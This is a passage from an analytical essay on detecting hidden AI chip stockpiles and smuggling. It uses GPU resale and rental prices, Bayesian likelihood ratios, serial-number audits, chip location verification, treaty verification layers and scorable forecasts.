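Nobody publishes a regular count of servers resold, so the predictions about resale volumes rest on anecdotes. At an event for trading GPU contracts in San Francisco's young compute market, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, though sellers may be more likely to attend. Some AI companies there were trying to pass on to others capacity they had already rented.

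Resale prices are easier to find. SMM recorded a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, but cautions that a single quote doesn't reflect the whole market. It also reported that H200 server prices had risen for three months in a row and that buyers cared more about certainty of delivery than about price. Used servers gain value when new ones are expensive, but in China the smuggling crackdown also raised their value.

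Changes in delivery times during the year point towards a lack of powered sites. In the spring, customers had to wait until June or July for new Blackwell clusters. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and some sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery. But servers with power and a working network were still scarce. In early December, Elon Musk said he urgently wanted to rent GB300s, but only if they were already online.

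Musk added that rents were rising for large, well-connected groups of GPUs and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000, according to IBTimes UK. He both buys and sells compute, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, a single index could rise or fall depending on the size of the deals it includes.

The timing best fits rising demand. Token use, AI companies' revenue and rents all surged in the first half of the year, and the labs that bought the most compute publicly said they were buying it. A large stockpile could have grown at the same time, but the data can be explained without one. To find out whether a particular company has a stockpile, an analyst needs a way to combine prices with other evidence.

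### Adding up the clues

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a clue. It is the probability of seeing the clue if the hidden holding exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the holding doesn't exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before looking at the new evidence, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain company secretly owns at least 50,000 H100e. This probability is the prior, and it corresponds to odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. The prior has to refer to a specific holding, because the chance that someone somewhere has hidden chips is close to 100%.

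The analyst then sees a price movement that is three times as likely if the holding exists as if it doesn't. This raises the odds to 0.158, a probability of about 14%. The analyst also finds from customs records that the company imported far more chips than its data centres seem to contain. If that mismatch is ten times as likely with a hidden holding as without one, and is independent of the price movement, the odds rise to 1.58 and the probability to 61%.

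A likelihood ratio of 3 is higher than price evidence would usually provide. If prices typically move by 10% a month, an alarm that goes off in 5% of ordinary months would go off in about 6% of months in which someone released 100,000 H100e onto the world market. The resulting likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a 5% prior only to 6%. A ratio of 3 would require a release of about 570,000 H100e if the elasticities add up to 0.3, or 1.9 million if they add up to 1.

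The calculation also goes wrong if the two clues share a source. Suppose a broker wrongly believes that the company is hoarding chips. The broker raises prices and tells a researcher to look for missing shipments in records that turn out to be incomplete. The analyst then counts the higher prices and the seemingly missing shipments as separate evidence, though both stem from the broker's mistake.

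To see the size of the error, suppose the price clue appears in 60% of cases with a hidden holding and 20% of cases without one, a ratio of 3, while the mismatch appears in 50% and 5%, a ratio of 10. If every false mismatch comes from the same mistakes that produce false price clues, then among cases that already have a price clue, the mismatch appears in 25% of those without a hidden holding (5% ÷ 20%). If it still appears in 50% of those with a hidden holding, its ratio falls from 10 to 2.

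| Relation between the clues | Ratio for the second clue | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 61% |
| False clues share a source | 2 | 24% |
| Second clue only repeats the first | 1 | 14% |

The strength of each new clue depends on how much more likely it is if there is a hidden holding than if there isn't, given everything the analyst already knows. Clues in this field often share a source. The two conflicting sets of rental figures for October both came from a16z's charts, so they count as one observation, even though they appeared in different countries. The two gaps of 50,000 chips in Megaspeed's records may also involve the same chips.

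The absence of an expected clue is also evidence. If an inspection would find a real holding 90% of the time and would never report one that isn't there, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. That would exactly cancel the evidence from the independent shipment mismatch and bring the probability back to 14%.

### Evidence that could confirm a holding

A serial-number audit compares the manufacturer's list of chips sold to a company with the chips in its buildings. Auditors don't need to check every chip. If the company can't produce a share *m* of its chips, a random sample of *n* serial numbers will include at least one missing chip with this probability:

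1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 37% are missing, as the gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inspections suggests, a sample of ten has a 99% chance. The auditors have to choose the serial numbers from the seller's records, because an owner could otherwise show them only the chips that are there. They also need to inspect all the sites at about the same time, so that nobody can move chips between them. An audit can prove that a chip is missing, but finding out where it went takes further work.

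Site inspections can happen without new technology if the owner or government agrees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the US government's Blue Lantern programme as an existing model for exports. The programme checks buyers of American defence equipment before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Such checks would have been useful in the case of the Bangkok company that bought $2.5 billion of servers without an obvious place to run them.

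A chip registry would record every owner of a chip from the factory onwards. If a chip were then missing from a data centre without explanation, its absence would count as evidence of a hidden holding. It doesn't today, because most owners have no duty to say where their chips are. Starting a registry would be difficult because millions of chips have already changed hands, and governments would first have to rely on owners' reports and inspections to locate them. Owners could also leave chips out, so a registry would need regular audits.

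Newer chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, or about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make a chip seem closer to the server than it is. They could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer in Singapore, which *Mechanisms to Verify* describes as the main security problem.

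Location checks also can't locate chips stored without power, because those chips don't reply, whether they are in an Amazon warehouse or a smuggler's. The paper estimates that it would take two to five years to design new chips with stronger security and for those chips to make up most of the world's stock. Adding a secure processor to existing servers might take one to three years.

Court records and public filings can connect chips to a named company and address. According to an EconoTimes summary, documents filed in China link the GB300 rack that secured a $14 million loan to a Shanghai site with ties to Megaspeed, and also mention a separate GB200 server. A filing like this is much stronger evidence than a price, because a rack that never reached China is unlikely to appear in a Chinese loan agreement. But it covers 72 chips, and is weak evidence about the 50,000 that seem to be missing.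 An indictment usually covers more chips, but it remains an allegation until a defendant admits it or a court rules.

Insiders can provide such evidence earlier if they have a reason to come forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the US securities regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed misuse of customers' money by the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. Money may not be enough where a state controls its workers' communications, so the paper also recommends regular in-person interviews.

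### Why researchers prefer to track chips

Researchers who study how to verify an AI treaty mostly favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives three reasons.

Small sites are hard to find among ordinary data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Twenty such clusters could together supply 100,000 H100s for training one AI model. A government determined to break a treaty could probably afford a 30% increase in cost from dividing the work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also assume that training across many sites will become efficient, and conclude that verification has to cover both small and large data centres.

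In 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, so inspectors would waste much of their time on buildings without AI chips. Some of those buildings house military or intelligence networks, and governments would be reluctant to let foreigners in.

AI chip production, by contrast, depends on fewer than 20 factories, according to the paper. Inspectors could watch all of them and record each chip before anyone could hide it.

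This argument is convincing for future chips but weaker for those already sold. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, monitoring chip factories in 2027 won't locate them. Inspectors would need to find the sites where the chips are kept or wait for the chips to wear out. A country could also build a factory in secret, although the equipment is so specialised that hiding a factory would be harder than hiding a cluster. The paper therefore recommends monitoring both chips and data centres. It adds that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic rules, because companies have fewer ways to hide things than states do.

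*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the search for undeclared chips from checks on what declared chips are doing. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information only supplement these. As in the likelihood calculation, independence matters because six checks that fail together are no better than one. The first three layers need research before anyone can rely on them, so only the last three, which depend on people, are available at short notice.

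### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Until stronger checks exist, analysts can at least state their estimates so that later disclosures show who was right. "China has far more chips than people think" can never turn out to be wrong. A forecast about a particular company might look like this:

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Holder | Company X and its subsidiaries |
| Quantity | At least 50,000 H100e missing from its public statements |
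| Conversion | Peak 8-bit rate divided by the H100's, using specifications on the day of the forecast |
| Date of the holding | 31 December 2026 |
| Evidence that settles it | A published audit, company filing or court judgment |
| Deadline for the evidence | 31 December 2028 |
| If no such evidence appears | The forecast doesn't count |
| Probability | 14% |

If missing evidence counted as "no", forecasters could score well by always giving low probabilities, because owners of hidden chips rarely announce them. But leaving out unsettled cases also skews the results, since a court case is more likely when there is something to find. Forecasts are therefore best tested on companies that will disclose their chip counts whatever they turn out to be. Amazon's announcement of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips was such a test for Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million, and Megaspeed's inventory could be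 another if the company publishes it.

The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If there was no hidden holding, an analyst who counted one clue twice and said 61% would score 0.37, while one who said 14% would score 0.02. If the holding existed, the scores would be 0.15 and 0.74. One result proves little, but habitual double-counting leads to worse scores over many forecasts.

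Estimates of a quantity need a range as well as a median. If an analyst publishes ten independent 90% intervals, about nine should contain the true value. An interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents can be checked only if someone eventually obtains a reliable count.

Price forecasts are quicker to score, but they need to name the price series they refer to, because EconoTimes' two October measures of the H100 rental rate were 29% apart. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily Platts prices for on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips in the United States. Each price refers to 1:30 p.m. Central Time, which leaves little room to dispute whether a forecast was right.

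A known release of chips would allow analysts to test the price method. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which also rents out AI data centres. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53. Analysts can write down the effect they expect before the chips change hands. Assuming the neocloud short-term market is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, 50,000 more chips should lower rents by about 10% if the elasticities add up to 0.3, and by about 3% if they add up to 1. H200 rents rose by 14.7% in one week in November, so it would take several such releases to tell which figure is closer.
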